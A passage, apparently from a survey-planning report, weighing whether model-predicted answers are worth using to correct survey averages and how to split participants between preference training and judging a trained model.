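If answers to a few questions have changed, the team can rake the old records to match the new shares, but the associations between values will still date from 2018.

The team can use the same 400 people to check whether synthetic answers are worth using to update the averages. A model predicts their answers to all 20 questions, which costs about $16 at the assumed price, and the team calculates the correlation between predicted and actual answers for each question. At a correlation of 0.3, correction is worth as much as recruiting about 40 more people, which would cost £160 and be simpler. At 0.8, it is worth as much as recruiting 711 more people, which would cost about £2,800, so correction is probably worth setting up.

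If the old survey holds up, 400 of the 600 people in the comparison study supply preferences for training, and the other 200 judge the trained model's answers later. If each of those 200 made four judgements, the test would have 800, just above the 780 needed to detect a 55 per cent preference. But the judgements wouldn't all be independent, so the test could still be inconclusive. The team would have about £4,100 left, enough for about 290 more people. It should use that money to extend the test before it pays for more profiles.
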